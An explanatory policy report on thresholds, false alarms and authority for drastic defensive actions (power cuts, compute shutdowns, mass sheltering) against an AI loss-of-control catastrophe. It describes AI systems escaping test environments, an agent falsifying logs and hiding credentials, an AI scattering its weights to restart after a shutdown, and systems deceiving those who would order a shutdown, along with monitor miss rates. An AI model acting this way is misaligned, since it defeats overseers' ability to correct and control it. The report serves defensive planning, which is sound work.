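# When to take drastic defensive action against an AI catastrophe: thresholds, false alarms and authority

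## The actions in question and the two ways to be wrong

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system. Most research on it concerns prevention, but since 2025 a smaller group of researchers has asked what a government could do if prevention failed. Some of their answers are drastic defensive actions, which protect a whole society by stopping something it depends on. Examples include cutting off electricity, shutting down computing, and ordering whole populations to take shelter. Whoever ordered such an action would act on incomplete evidence, and would do great harm if there turned out to be no attack.

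Until 2026, drastic defensive action against AI was a subject only for planning and exercises. In June of that year, a US Commerce Department order to the AI developer Anthropic became a de facto global shutdown of the company's two newest models, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). In July, OpenAI models under test escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A day after OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged the break-in, two members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

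### Defences that work without knowing the method

Defenders usually prepare for a known threat, for example by making a vaccine for a pathogen or a patch for a software flaw. But a rapidly improving AI system could attack with a technology that no human had foreseen. People disagree about how seriously to take this. A researcher at RAND, an American policy research organisation, wrote in Scientific American that some people think a superintelligence would almost certainly use something like nanotechnology to wipe out humanity, while forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent. The RAND team doubted that such predictions were much use for policy. The case for defences that work whatever the method of attack doesn't depend on these predictions, though, because it assumes only that nobody can list every possible method in advance.

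Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, names five "survival dependencies" of AI systems: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and the generation and distribution of power. A system operating at global scale needs all five to run and act, whatever it is planning, so defenders who remove one can hamper a plan they do not understand. Gruetzemacher lists the five roughly in order of how much collateral damage shutting them down would do, ending with power, which would do the most.

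*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour RAND exercise in which current and former officials and policy analysts played a US National Security Council committee. In the scenario, a cyberattack through vehicles, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. Players looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

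The argument has a gap, because a method that nobody foresaw might avoid one of the dependencies, for example by using a private power supply. Some weapons also keep working without their maker once released. An engineered pathogen would go on spreading after the computers that designed it were shut down. The remaining blunt defence against such a weapon is to keep people away from it.

### Grid cut, compute shutdown, mass sheltering

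A grid cut is the deliberate disconnection of electricity to anything from one data centre to a whole region. It is meant to stop the computers the attacker runs on and, at regional scale, the factories and machines it might be using. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) ranks it last of six escalating responses because it is the least precise and most disruptive. The first five are monitoring, voluntary disconnection from networks, shutdown of the model by its developer, shutdown of the building by its operator, and compelled disconnection from networks.

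Backup power is the main limit on cutting a data centre's grid power. Colgan and colleagues note that data centres kept running after losing their grid connection in two recent events. Some new sites barely need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that use on-site power as their main supply. A small off-grid site in Virginia ran on diesel generators when its gas turbines failed for 24 hours. Finding the right building may also be hard, because serving a model takes far less computing than training it, and the sites that could do so are smaller, more numerous and less visible.

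A compute shutdown stops AI models, or the data centres and networks they run on. At the narrow end, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes a commercial product that lets an operator halt a single request, a single agent or a company's entire account. The broadest option is to shut down the internet itself. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that every layer in between has both targeted and broad options. For example, an engineer can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

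The chief limit of a compute shutdown is that it stops only machines that somebody can find and control. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer as saying that in the local case "You literally unplug a cable", but that doing it globally is "an almost impossible thing to do". *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what a global internet shutdown would take. One way is to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, so a single government might conceivably move fast. But other servers keep copies of the root records, most lookups would fail only after about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Another way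 is physical disconnection, which would involve more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Closing the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, which might slow a rogue system badly but would leave every existing copy in place. Vermeer concludes that such a shutdown contains an AI without eradicating it.

Mass sheltering means ordering a large population to stay indoors, take cover or evacuate. It keeps people away from whatever the attacker has released or sent, such as a pathogen, a toxic cloud or armed machines, but does nothing to the attacker. Neither Gruetzemacher's classes of containment nor Colgan and colleagues' ladder includes it, presumably because both concern ways of stopping the AI.

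The chief limit on sheltering is time, because people run short of food, water and medical care while the attacker can carry on. Sheltering also depends on the method of attack more than the other two actions do. A closed room helps against smoke or gas outside but may be dangerous in a flood, so officials have to guess at least the type of hazard before telling people to stay in or get out. They also need working phones and broadcasts to give the order, so a government that cut the power or the networks first might be unable to tell anyone to shelter.

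### Four outcomes and one trade-off

Either an attack is under way or it is not, and either the authorities act in time or they do not.

| | The attack is real | There is no attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The authorities act in time | Justified action | False alarm |
| They do not act, or act too late | Miss | Justified inaction |

These labels describe how things turned out, which is different from whether the decision was a good one. An official who shuts down a data centre on a one-in-three chance of attack, and then learns that there was none, has produced a false alarm and may still have decided correctly. Sometimes nobody will learn which box they were in. If a shutdown stops an attack before it does any visible damage, what the public sees afterwards is a shutdown and no attack, exactly as it would after a false alarm. ("False alarm" also covers a mistaken warning on which nobody acts.)

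The threshold is the probability of attack above which acting is better than not acting. Lowering it reduces misses and adds false alarms. A test by Anthropic, which ran an AI monitor ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks, illustrates the effect on misses. By Scribner's account, the monitor missed 20 of the attacks on every run, caught 8 on every run, and caught the other 12 on only some runs. A rule that sounded the alarm only when all ten runs flagged an attack would miss 32 of the 40, while a rule that required a single flag would miss 20.

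Catching the twelve extra attacks means accepting more false alarms. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags a harmless job in 1 percent of runs (an invented figure), independently each time. Under the ten-out-of-ten rule, a false alarm would almost never happen. Under the one-flag rule, the chance for each harmless job is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent, so 1,000 harmless jobs would set off about 96 false alarms. Requiring fewer flags amounts to acting at a lower probability of attack. Even the one-flag rule misses the 20 attacks that the monitor never flagged. Reducing both kinds of error at once takes a better monitor or a second source of evidence.

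How far to lower the threshold depends on how much harm the action does. OpenAI has set a low threshold for pausing a training run, which does little harm and is easy to reverse. Under the procedure reported in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), staff who receive an alert must pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The same rule applied to a regional power grid would cut power to hospitals whenever staff failed to rule out a false alarm in time. Gruetzemacher would set the threshold for each class of measure roughly in proportion to the damage it does. Gruetzemacher also argues that false positives make automatic triggers generally unsuitable for the largest shutdowns, with a possible exception where loss of control has already crippled people's ability to respond.

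### One alarm, from signal to stand-down

An alarm has to pass through six steps: signal, assessment, threshold, authority, execution and stand-down. Colgan and colleagues describe a scenario that can illustrate these steps. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading AI model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented space in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the resulting agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates unrecorded credentials, extracts payments disguised as consulting fees, and gives the firm falsified logs.

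At the signal step, then, the people best placed to notice a problem see nothing unusual. Real signals can also arrive without anyone acting on them. OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs before its models reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Suppose a hospital's security staff spot the intrusion and call the authorities. Someone must then assess what is happening and who is doing it, and may blame the wrong party. Whom the players blamed mattered more than almost anything else in the RAND exercises. Those who suspected China wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait, while those who suspected a rogue AI wanted China's quick help in locking down networks. Players judged that the United States could hardly do both. An assessor may also mistake a faulty reading for an attack.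 The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov avoided this error in 1983 when he judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false.

The next step is to decide whether the probability of attack is above the threshold. People would usually act too late because they could not agree soon enough that it was. For example, odd consulting fees look like fraud, which does not justify cutting off a data centre. Fear can cause the opposite error. Players in the RAND exercises said that uncertainty about further attacks would sway them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures.

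Someone who is convinced that drastic action is needed may still lack the authority to take it. The developer in the scenario has no operational control over the adapted agent. If the firms involved will not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic route. They find that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly.

The next step is execution. Feldgoise and colleagues say an order has to specify where the incident originates, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. An order can fail on any of these points. It can also be carried out as planned and still not stop the incident, for example if the utility opens the right breaker but the building's generators restore power a few seconds later.

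Stand-down, the restoration of service, can come too early or too late. Gruetzemacher describes an agent that has split up its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) and hidden the pieces on consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news for signs that restrictions are easing and then restarts the system. If service is restored before the threat is gone, the original danger returns, and the AI has now learned from a failed attempt. Waiting too long is also an error because the harm from the measure grows each day, and after a false alarm the delay has no benefit to offset that harm.

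If each of the six steps worked 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only about 53 percent of the time. Assuming independence is probably too optimistic. Colgan and colleagues observe that a capable system could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or compromise the equipment that would carry it out, so an adversarial system would try to make several steps fail at once.

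### Waiting too long, or acting for the wrong reasons

Decision-makers may hesitate too long because the harm from a drastic action is immediate and nearly certain, while the attack is only probable. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives work against using a kill switch even where building one is trivial, because a company that shuts its system down loses operations and falls behind competitors. A head of government would have far more to lose. Delay may also make action less effective. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable system has escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify. Modest measures might work during that window and fail after it. To make the action more survivable, Gruetzemacher proposes stockpiling food and medicine and building spare power capacity, on the view that leaders will more readily order something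 they believe the country can withstand.

The opposite worry is that leaders will use such a power on weak evidence, or for purposes unrelated to AI. After the June order, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein complained, in an article summarised by Small Wars Journal, that the US government has enormous power over the most advanced AI and no coherent legal standard for when to use it. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. Participants in two of the RAND exercises raised civil rights and security concerns about building shutdown switches into networked products. Both concerns seem fair, because a government could use the switches to cut off a region's networks and silence protesters, and a thief who stole the codes could cause a damaging shutdown when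 there was no AI attack.

Safeguards against misuse tend to delay action further. Requiring a second signature or a judge's approval makes abuse harder but takes hours, after which a modest measure may no longer be enough. Letting a junior official or an automatic system act at once saves that time but removes the person who might have noticed that the warning was false.

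## How likely an attack must be before acting is worth the cost

Highway authorities face a lower-stakes version of this decision every winter. When there is a 20 percent chance of ice, they must choose between salting the roads, which costs money even if no ice forms, and leaving them untreated, which leads to far greater losses if it does. Meteorologists have a simple rule for such choices, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to work by Ångström in 1922. Volcanologists have applied the rule to evacuating cities, and it also gives a threshold for drastic defensive action against an AI catastrophe.

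### The cost-loss rule

*Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) derives the rule for when to cancel an event that bad weather would ruin. Cancelling costs C whatever the weather. Going ahead costs nothing in good weather and L in bad weather. If the probability of bad weather is p, going ahead has an expected cost of pL, which is the average cost over many such occasions. Cancelling is cheaper when C is less than pL, which means when p > C/L. If a ruined event would cost ten times as much as a cancelled one, the organiser should cancel when the chance of bad weather is above 10 percent.

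Cancelling an event avoids the whole loss, but a grid cut or a compute shutdown probably wouldn't, because some of the attacker's machines would keep running. Let e be the share of the loss that the action averts. Doing nothing still has an expected cost of pL. Acting costs C plus the expected loss that gets through anyway, which is p(1 − e)L. Acting is cheaper when

C + p(1 − e)L < pL, which simplifies to p > C/(eL).

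Suppose, for illustration, that a shutdown would do $20 billion of harm, with deaths and injuries converted into money, and that an attack would do $10 trillion of harm, half of which the shutdown would avert. The threshold is then $20 billion divided by $5 trillion, or 0.4 percent, so officials following the rule would shut everything down if the chance of an attack were at least 1 in 250.

A country that always acted at exactly 0.4 percent would break even, though acting on so small a chance seems reckless. It would carry out about 250 shutdowns for each real attack. Together, those shutdowns would cost $5 trillion and avert $5 trillion of harm. At any higher probability, the country would come out ahead.

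The threshold depends heavily on e, the share of the loss that the shutdown would avert. This is probably the hardest of the three inputs to estimate when nobody understands the attacker's method. If the shutdown averted only 5 percent of the loss, the threshold would rise to 4 percent. If the shutdown's cost, C, were larger than the loss it averted, eL, the threshold would be above 100 percent, and even a certain attack would not justify acting.

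### Thresholds for evacuating a volcano

Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, used the rule to work out when Italy should evacuate the "red zone" around Vesuvius. An evacuation costs the number of people times R, the average economic loss per person. If the volcano erupts, the benefit is the number of people times E, the proportion whose lives the evacuation would save, times V, the amount society is willing to pay to save a life. The number of people cancels out, so the threshold probability of eruption is R/(VE).

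They estimated R at about 8,000 euros for a three-month evacuation. They based V on a relocation scheme in which the authorities offered families 30,000 euros, or about 8,600 euros per person, to leave the red zone for good. A long-term resident had roughly a 1 percent chance of dying in an eruption, so the offer implied about 860,000 euros per life saved, which they rounded down to 800,000. For E they used simulations of pyroclastic flows, which are fast avalanches of hot gas and ash. One flow would cover 10 to 20 percent of the area, and some people would not have left in time, so they put E at 10 percent. R/V is 0.01, so the threshold is 0.01/0.10, or 10 percent.

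The same prices gave a much lower threshold for Campi Flegrei, a volcanic field on the other side of Naples. Nobody knows where in the field an eruption would start, so Marzocchi and Woo divided the area into one-kilometre squares and estimated how likely a flow was to reach each one. A flow would kill nearly everyone in a square it reached, so E is close to 1 and the threshold for evacuating that square is 1 percent. The tenfold difference in thresholds comes entirely from how much good the evacuation would do if the danger proved real.

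Scientists may find such thresholds uncomfortably low. In evacuation exercises near Naples and Auckland, some volcanologists tended not to call for an evacuation until an eruption was fairly probable. Marzocchi and Woo think waiting may suit scientists, who do not want to be blamed for a false alarm, better than residents, who may find a 5 percent chance of a pyroclastic flow intolerable. An adviser deciding whether to recommend a grid cut would probably feel the same pressure to wait.

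A threshold can also look more precise than it is. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* (Wild, Bebbington and colleagues, 2023) calculated four thresholds for Auckland, which is built on a volcanic field. They ranged from about 0.3 percent to 2 percent, depending on whether the evacuation lasted one month or three and whether a life was valued at NZ$1.8 million or NZ$4.46 million. All of these inputs are defensible, so officials who saw a 1 percent chance of an eruption could justify either evacuating or waiting. Volcanologists have also had limited success in getting governments to commit to such rules. *State of volcanic eruption forecasting* (Marzocchi, Leonard and Anderson, July 2025) reported that no protocols for these decisions were yet in place.

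### What an hour's wait is worth

The basic rule assumes that officials must act now or not at all. They can usually wait for more information, and *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) criticises the standard analysis of hurricane preparations for leaving out the value of waiting.

Suppose the probability of attack in the earlier shutdown example is 1 percent, which is above the threshold. Acting now averts an expected $50 billion of harm (1 percent of half of $10 trillion) and costs $20 billion, for a net benefit of $30 billion. Officials could first spend an hour on a check that rules out 95 percent of false alarms and no real attacks. They would then act in the 1 percent of cases where the attack is real and in 5 percent of the other 99 percent, or 5.95 percent of cases in all. The expected cost of acting would fall from $20 billion to about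 $1.2 billion.

Waiting also gives the attacker an hour, so the shutdown will avert less harm. If e falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the expected harm averted is $40 billion and waiting nets about $38.8 billion, which is better than acting now. If e falls to 0.3, waiting nets about $28.8 billion and officials should act at once. Waiting and acting now are equally good if e falls to about 0.31.

The answer also depends on p, as these net benefits in billions of dollars show.

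| Probability of attack | Act now | Check first, e falls to 0.4 | Check first, e falls to 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | −15.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 30.0 | 38.8 | 28.8 |
| 10% | 480.0 | 397.1 | 297.1 |

If the probability of an attack is 0.1 percent, acting immediately would be a mistake, but it is worth checking the alarm and acting if it holds up. At 10 percent, checking does far more harm than good, because a real attack is likely enough that losing an hour matters more than avoiding a false alarm. If e falls to 0.4, checking first is the best choice for any probability between about 0.03 and 1.9 percent.

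The assumption that the check never dismisses a real attack is optimistic, because a capable AI system might forge the evidence that clears it. If e falls to 0.4 and the probability of an attack is 1 percent, checking is not worthwhile if it dismisses more than about 22 percent of real attacks.

Marzocchi and Woo worked out a similar test for whether officials should evacuate or wait for the next volcano bulletin. Officials should evacuate now if the extra share of people left in the danger zone by waiting would exceed C/L times the odds that the threat will have fallen, rather than risen, by then. If the threat is as likely to fall as to rise and C/L is 0.1, that threshold is 10 percent. Marzocchi and Woo expect that evacuating immediately would usually be right around Naples, where traffic might gridlock.

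When a defensive action takes a long time, officials have to order it before they know whether it is needed. They must order hurricane evacuations, for example, days before landfall, while the storm's track is still uncertain. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* finds that officials who accept at most a 10 percent chance of failing to evacuate before a strike must accept that at least 76 percent of evacuations will be false alarms, and over 90 percent in some places. Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, estimates that in some regions each six-hour cut in the time needed to evacuate can reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10 percent.

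The same reasoning favours preparing a shutdown in advance and taking cheap partial measures during the check, such as isolating the most suspicious data centre. In the example, at a 1 percent probability of attack, a measure that kept e at 0.4 through the hour instead of letting it fall to 0.3 would be worth $10 billion.

### Watching a stream of signals

A monitoring centre gets readings continuously and could sound the alarm after any of them. Sequential detection is the branch of statistics that deals with choosing when to do so. The readings follow one pattern while everything is normal and may switch to another at some unknown moment. Waiting for more readings makes a false alarm less likely but leaves less time to act if the danger is real.

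The statistician E. S. Page proposed the best-known method, CUSUM (cumulative sum), in 1954. Each reading's score is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reading is if an attack is under way than if it is not. Suspicious readings therefore score above zero and reassuring ones below. The monitor adds up the scores, resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, and sounds the alarm when the total reaches a set level. Without the reset, months of quiet readings would build up a large negative total that a real attack would have to cancel out before the alarm could sound.

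Statisticians judge such a rule by the average time until a false alarm when nothing has changed and the average delay in detecting a real change. Page measured the delay for a change present from the beginning, according to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025). Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proposed simple rules for reacting to such changes and studied how well they perform when false alarms must be rare. He used a stricter measure than Page's, the average delay under the worst possible timing of the change and the worst possible earlier readings. He showed that the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay to the shortest any rule could achieve approaches one as the required average time until a false alarm grows.

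*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the average of some noisy readings shifts after the 500th by a tenth of their normal spread. The shift is too small to see on a plot. With the alarm level set at 2, CUSUM detected it 60 readings later. With the level at 1, it would have detected the shift sooner but also sounded a false alarm at reading 112.

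The delay grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. Suppose that a monitor takes one reading an hour and that each reading during a real attack adds 0.5 to the total on average. By the standard approximation, a rule that gives one false alarm a year would take about 18 hours to detect an attack. One false alarm a decade would mean about 23 hours, and one a century about 27. If each false alarm led to a $20 billion shutdown, going from one a year to one a century would save almost $20 billion a year and add nine hours of delay. That would be well worth it if attacks unfold slowly, but not if most of the benefit of acting is lost within an hour.

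CUSUM works this well only if its designers know roughly what the readings would look like during an attack. They can't know this for an unforeseen method of attack, although they could watch for general symptoms such as unexplained network traffic. An attacker could also act slowly enough to look almost normal. If each reading added only 0.05 to the total, the rule with one false alarm a year would take more than a week to detect the attack. Readings that depend on earlier ones are less of a problem. *Change, dependence, and discovery* describes an extension of Lorden's result that covers many such cases.

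This kind of rule needs no estimate of p, which is useful when nobody has a good one. But somebody still has to choose how many false alarms to tolerate, and the sensible number depends on how often attacks happen. If there were one false alarm a year and one real attack a century, an alarm would imply a p of about 1 percent, which officials would still have to compare with the threshold.

### If the loss is human extinction

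So far L has been $10 trillion, but some people think an AI attack could kill everyone. Valuing 8 billion lives at $10 million each makes L $80 quadrillion, which lowers the threshold for the same $20 billion shutdown to one in two million. Counting the people who would otherwise have lived in the future lowers the threshold much further, so almost any alarm seems to justify acting.

The argument holds even if an attack is unlikely, because a country can recover from a mistaken shutdown but nobody would be left to recover from extinction. People know so little about what future AI systems could do that it is hard to see how an official could honestly put the probability of an attack below one in two million after a serious alarm.

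But by the same reasoning, officials should shut everything down even on days with no alarm. If the chance of an extinction attack is 2 percent per century, spread evenly, then the chance on any given day is about one in 1.8 million, which is above the threshold. Daily shutdowns would cost $7.3 trillion a year. The calculation goes wrong partly because it assumes that e, the share of the loss a shutdown would avert, is still half. Cutting the power on a day with no alarm would probably just lead an attacker to wait a day, so it would avert far less than that. Anyone worried about a steady background risk should compare daily shutdowns with other ways to reduce it, such as better security or slower AI development.

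The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the more general form of this problem Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for an enormous reward the next day. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But however unlikely Pascal thinks it is that the mugger will keep his promise, the mugger can promise a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. A government that acted on a one-in-two-million chance of an attack would have the same weakness. Anyone who could send a slightly credible threat could make it shut down its own power grid, and an AI system that wanted to cause chaos might find this easier than attacking.

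One response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has defended a version of it. But nobody has a principled place to put the cut-off, and ignored risks can add up. A one-in-a-million chance every day becomes about a 3.6 percent chance over a century.

Those who favour acting can also reply that an AI catastrophe is far more likely than what the mugger promises, since some forecasts put the chance of extinction by 2100 as high as 10 percent. That is a good reason to prepare, but a weaker reason to act on a particular alarm, which may be very unlikely to be real even if the risk over the century is substantial. The mugging objection is therefore strongest against alarms that are worrying only because the stakes are so large, and weak against an alarm that good evidence gives a 1 percent chance of being real.

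Another objection is that the action might itself cause a catastrophe. A rival nuclear power might mistake a sudden loss of communications for preparation for war, for example. Let q be the chance that the shutdown causes a disaster as bad as the attack. Acting now makes sense only if peL is greater than C + qL, so the threshold becomes

p > C/(eL) + q/e.

As L grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second does not change. If q is one in 10,000 and e is 0.5, the threshold cannot fall below one in 5,000, even if L is infinite. Defenders of the extinction argument would probably say that q is much smaller than this, because a blackout that killed thousands of people would still be nowhere near extinction, and they may well be right. But the decision would then depend on which of two tiny probabilities was larger, rather than on the size of L, and nobody has measured either probability.

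No government could afford to act every time the probability of an attack reached one in two million. A government that did so would carry out about two million shutdowns for each real attack. At $20 billion each, they would cost $40 quadrillion, or more than three centuries of the world's current output. C would also rise with each shutdown as stocks ran down and businesses failed. A very low threshold would turn many minor anomalies into alarms, so a government that used one could not rely on the usual reply that serious alarms will be rare and that each should be judged separately, which works for a government that expects one or two in a generation.

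People may also stop obeying warnings after too many false alarms. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, added this effect to the cost-loss rule by assuming that fewer people comply when forecasters warn at lower probabilities. In one case with a C/L of 0.01, the best threshold rose from 1 percent to about 30 percent, and using the higher threshold cut expected costs by more than half. This is a strong argument against a very low threshold for mass sheltering, which depends on people complying. It applies less directly to a grid cut, which works whether or not the public agrees, although legislators might take away the authority to order one after a few mistakes.

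In the same model, however, raising the threshold saved less than 5 percent when confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms. Officials waiting for an AI attack might well face the same conditions. They would then gain little by waiting for near-certainty, because they would hardly ever have it.

These objections do not show that extinction should count the same as an ordinary disaster. Higher stakes lower the threshold, and an alarm indicating a 0.1 percent chance of attack might justify drastic action if missing a real attack would probably lead to extinction. But higher stakes do not justify acting on every probability above zero.

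### Estimating p and deciding who pays

The formula does not help estimate p. Volcanologists can start from a historical record. Marzocchi and Woo count three large eruptions of Vesuvius in 2,000 years, which suggests about a 0.15 percent chance each year, and then adjust for earthquakes and other signs of unrest. There is no such record of AI systems attacking whole societies, so any base rate would rest on judgement and analogy.

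Even with a record, estimates can go wrong in ways that matter at low thresholds. An earlier Auckland model gave substantial weight to the assumption that an eruption could break out anywhere in the field. Wild and colleagues found that, with a threshold of 1.43 percent, a 31 percent chance of an eruption somewhere would have justified evacuating every part of the field, wherever the instruments located the unrest. A model of AI risk with a pessimistic starting assumption and a threshold of 0.4 percent could likewise justify drastic action whatever the evidence showed.

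The formula can still narrow the disagreement. Officials don't need to agree on whether p is 2 percent or 20 percent if the threshold is 0.4 percent and waiting would not help. They can also work backwards from a decision. In the shutdown example, an official who refuses to act at a 10 percent probability of attack must believe that the shutdown would avert less than 2 percent of the loss, or that C or L is very different from the figures given. Colleagues can then debate that belief. But neither approach helps if reasonable estimates of p run from 0.01 to 5 percent, because the threshold falls within that range.

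The formula also leaves out who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. Suppose one country would bear the whole $20 billion cost of a shutdown but only a quarter of the loss from an attack. If it counted only its own interests, its threshold would be 1.6 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for the world as a whole. At a 1 percent probability of attack, acting would cost that country a net $7.5 billion and benefit everyone else by $37.5 billion. Other countries could pay it to act and still benefit, but they could hardly negotiate the payment during the emergency.

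Payments within a country raise a similar issue. Marzocchi and Woo point out that giving evacuees food or a living allowance reduces their losses, and conclude that it lowers the probability of disaster at which evacuation is worth the cost. That is true for the evacuees, but most of the cost to society remains, because taxpayers fund the allowance. Compensation can make a shutdown fairer, and perhaps get more people to cooperate, without greatly reducing its total cost.

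Some losses cannot be compensated. A patient whose home ventilator stops during a grid cut may die to protect other people from an attack that was probably not happening. In the formula, that death adds a few million dollars to C. But in dangerous jobs such as mining, safety authorities limit the risk any worker may face, regardless of the benefit to the economy. A government could similarly limit the risk from a grid cut by requiring backup power for such patients first, which would save lives in a false alarm but could delay the cut in a real attack.

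## What a power cut, a compute shutdown or mass sheltering would cost

The $20 billion cost of a shutdown in the earlier example was invented. No government has cut the power, stopped computing or sheltered a population because of an AI attack, so real estimates have to come from accidents, wildfire precautions, censorship and evacuations. Some of the harm in those cases ended when normal life resumed, and customers later bought much of what they had gone without. But those cases also caused deaths, wrecked equipment and lost schooling, which a government couldn't undo after learning that an alarm was false.

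### Blackouts in North America and Spain

The blackout of 14 August 2003 hit an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario, and some Americans waited four days for power. *August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada* (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) cites estimates that it cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion, or roughly $7 billion to $18 billion at today's prices. The invented shutdown would therefore be a little worse than the 2003 blackout. Canada's output fell by 0.7 percent that August.

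Anderson and Bell (2012) used a statistical model of New York City's records from 1987 to 2005 to estimate how many people would have died on the two days of the blackout anyway, given the weather, the season and long-term trends. About 90 more people died than expected. Accidental deaths rose by 122 percent and deaths from disease by 25 percent. A count of only the obvious blackout deaths would probably have missed many of the disease deaths, because a heart attack caused by a blackout looks like any other heart attack.

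Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours on 28 April 2025. Officials reported eight deaths, half of them from causes such as carbon monoxide poisoning and fires, which happen when people improvise light, heat or power. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates that Spain had about 167 more deaths than expected over three days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, and finds no clear increase in Portugal. It calculated expected deaths with a model trained on data from 2010 to 2024, chosen from three because it best predicted deaths in early 2025. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated 147 extra deaths in Spain, but its range included zero.

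These researchers disagree about whether the victims would have died soon anyway. Over the full week, the estimate of excess deaths in Spain fell to 72, with a range from −202 to 319. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that some very frail people died a few days early, but the range is wide enough that all 167 deaths could have been extra. In New York, Anderson and Bell found that the risk of death stayed slightly raised for the rest of August, whereas early deaths among the frail would have lowered it. At $10 million a life, 167 deaths would add about $1.7 billion to the cost of acting, but far less if each person lost only a few days.

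Weather and frailty probably matter as much as the length of the cut. Konstantinoudis and Riou think mild weather may have kept the Iberian death toll down. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that losing power after Hurricane Irma was associated with about 25 percent more deaths among Florida nursing-home residents within a week and 10 percent more within a month. But *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found little effect on deaths in the Tokyo area.

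Estimates of what the blackout cost Spain differ by a factor of four. The main business lobby put the loss at €1.6 billion (Insurance Journal, *Companies Count the Costs After Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, 2025), while the government's preliminary upper limit was €800 million (Catalan News, *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m*, 2025). CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* arrived at less than €400 million by comparing card payments and cash withdrawals with those on normal Mondays and in places that kept their power. Household spending fell 34 percent that day, but households made up about half of the drop over the next two days.

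CaixaBank's figure is probably too low, because it assumes that investment, exports and government services lost nothing. The business lobby expected oil refineries to need a week or more to resume fully, and some industrial ovens had been damaged. A factory with a ruined oven keeps losing money after the power returns, whereas shoppers can make most delayed purchases a few days later.

### Cutting power on purpose in California

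The Californian utility PG&E began deliberately cutting power in 2019 in dry, windy weather, when a fallen line could start a wildfire. The year before, its lines had caused the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. These shutoffs resemble a drastic defensive action more than an accidental blackout does, because someone has to choose a definite harm to prevent a disaster that probably wouldn't have happened anyway.

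*Playing with Fire*, a report from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, applies much the same reasoning as the cost-loss rule. It uses 45 large wildfires that electrical equipment caused in ten years to calculate that 1,000 miles of line in a high-risk district have about a 1-in-400 chance of starting a large fire over three days, before allowing for the weather or the state of the equipment. It estimates that the shutoff of 9–12 October 2019 cost 750,000 customers $850 million to $1.7 billion, or about $1,100 to $2,300 each. It concludes that shutoffs cost more than they save unless they affect few customers.

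That conclusion depends on the record being a fair guide to the risk, and PG&E cuts power on the most dangerous days, when a fire is much more likely than average. The institute found that costs exceeded benefits even when it assumed that all the equipment was in poor condition, and so ten times more likely to start a fire. But the Camp Fire alone did a large share of the decade's damage, so anyone who expects another fire like it sooner than the record suggests will get a different answer. The same dispute would arise over the risk of an AI attack, for which there is no record at all.

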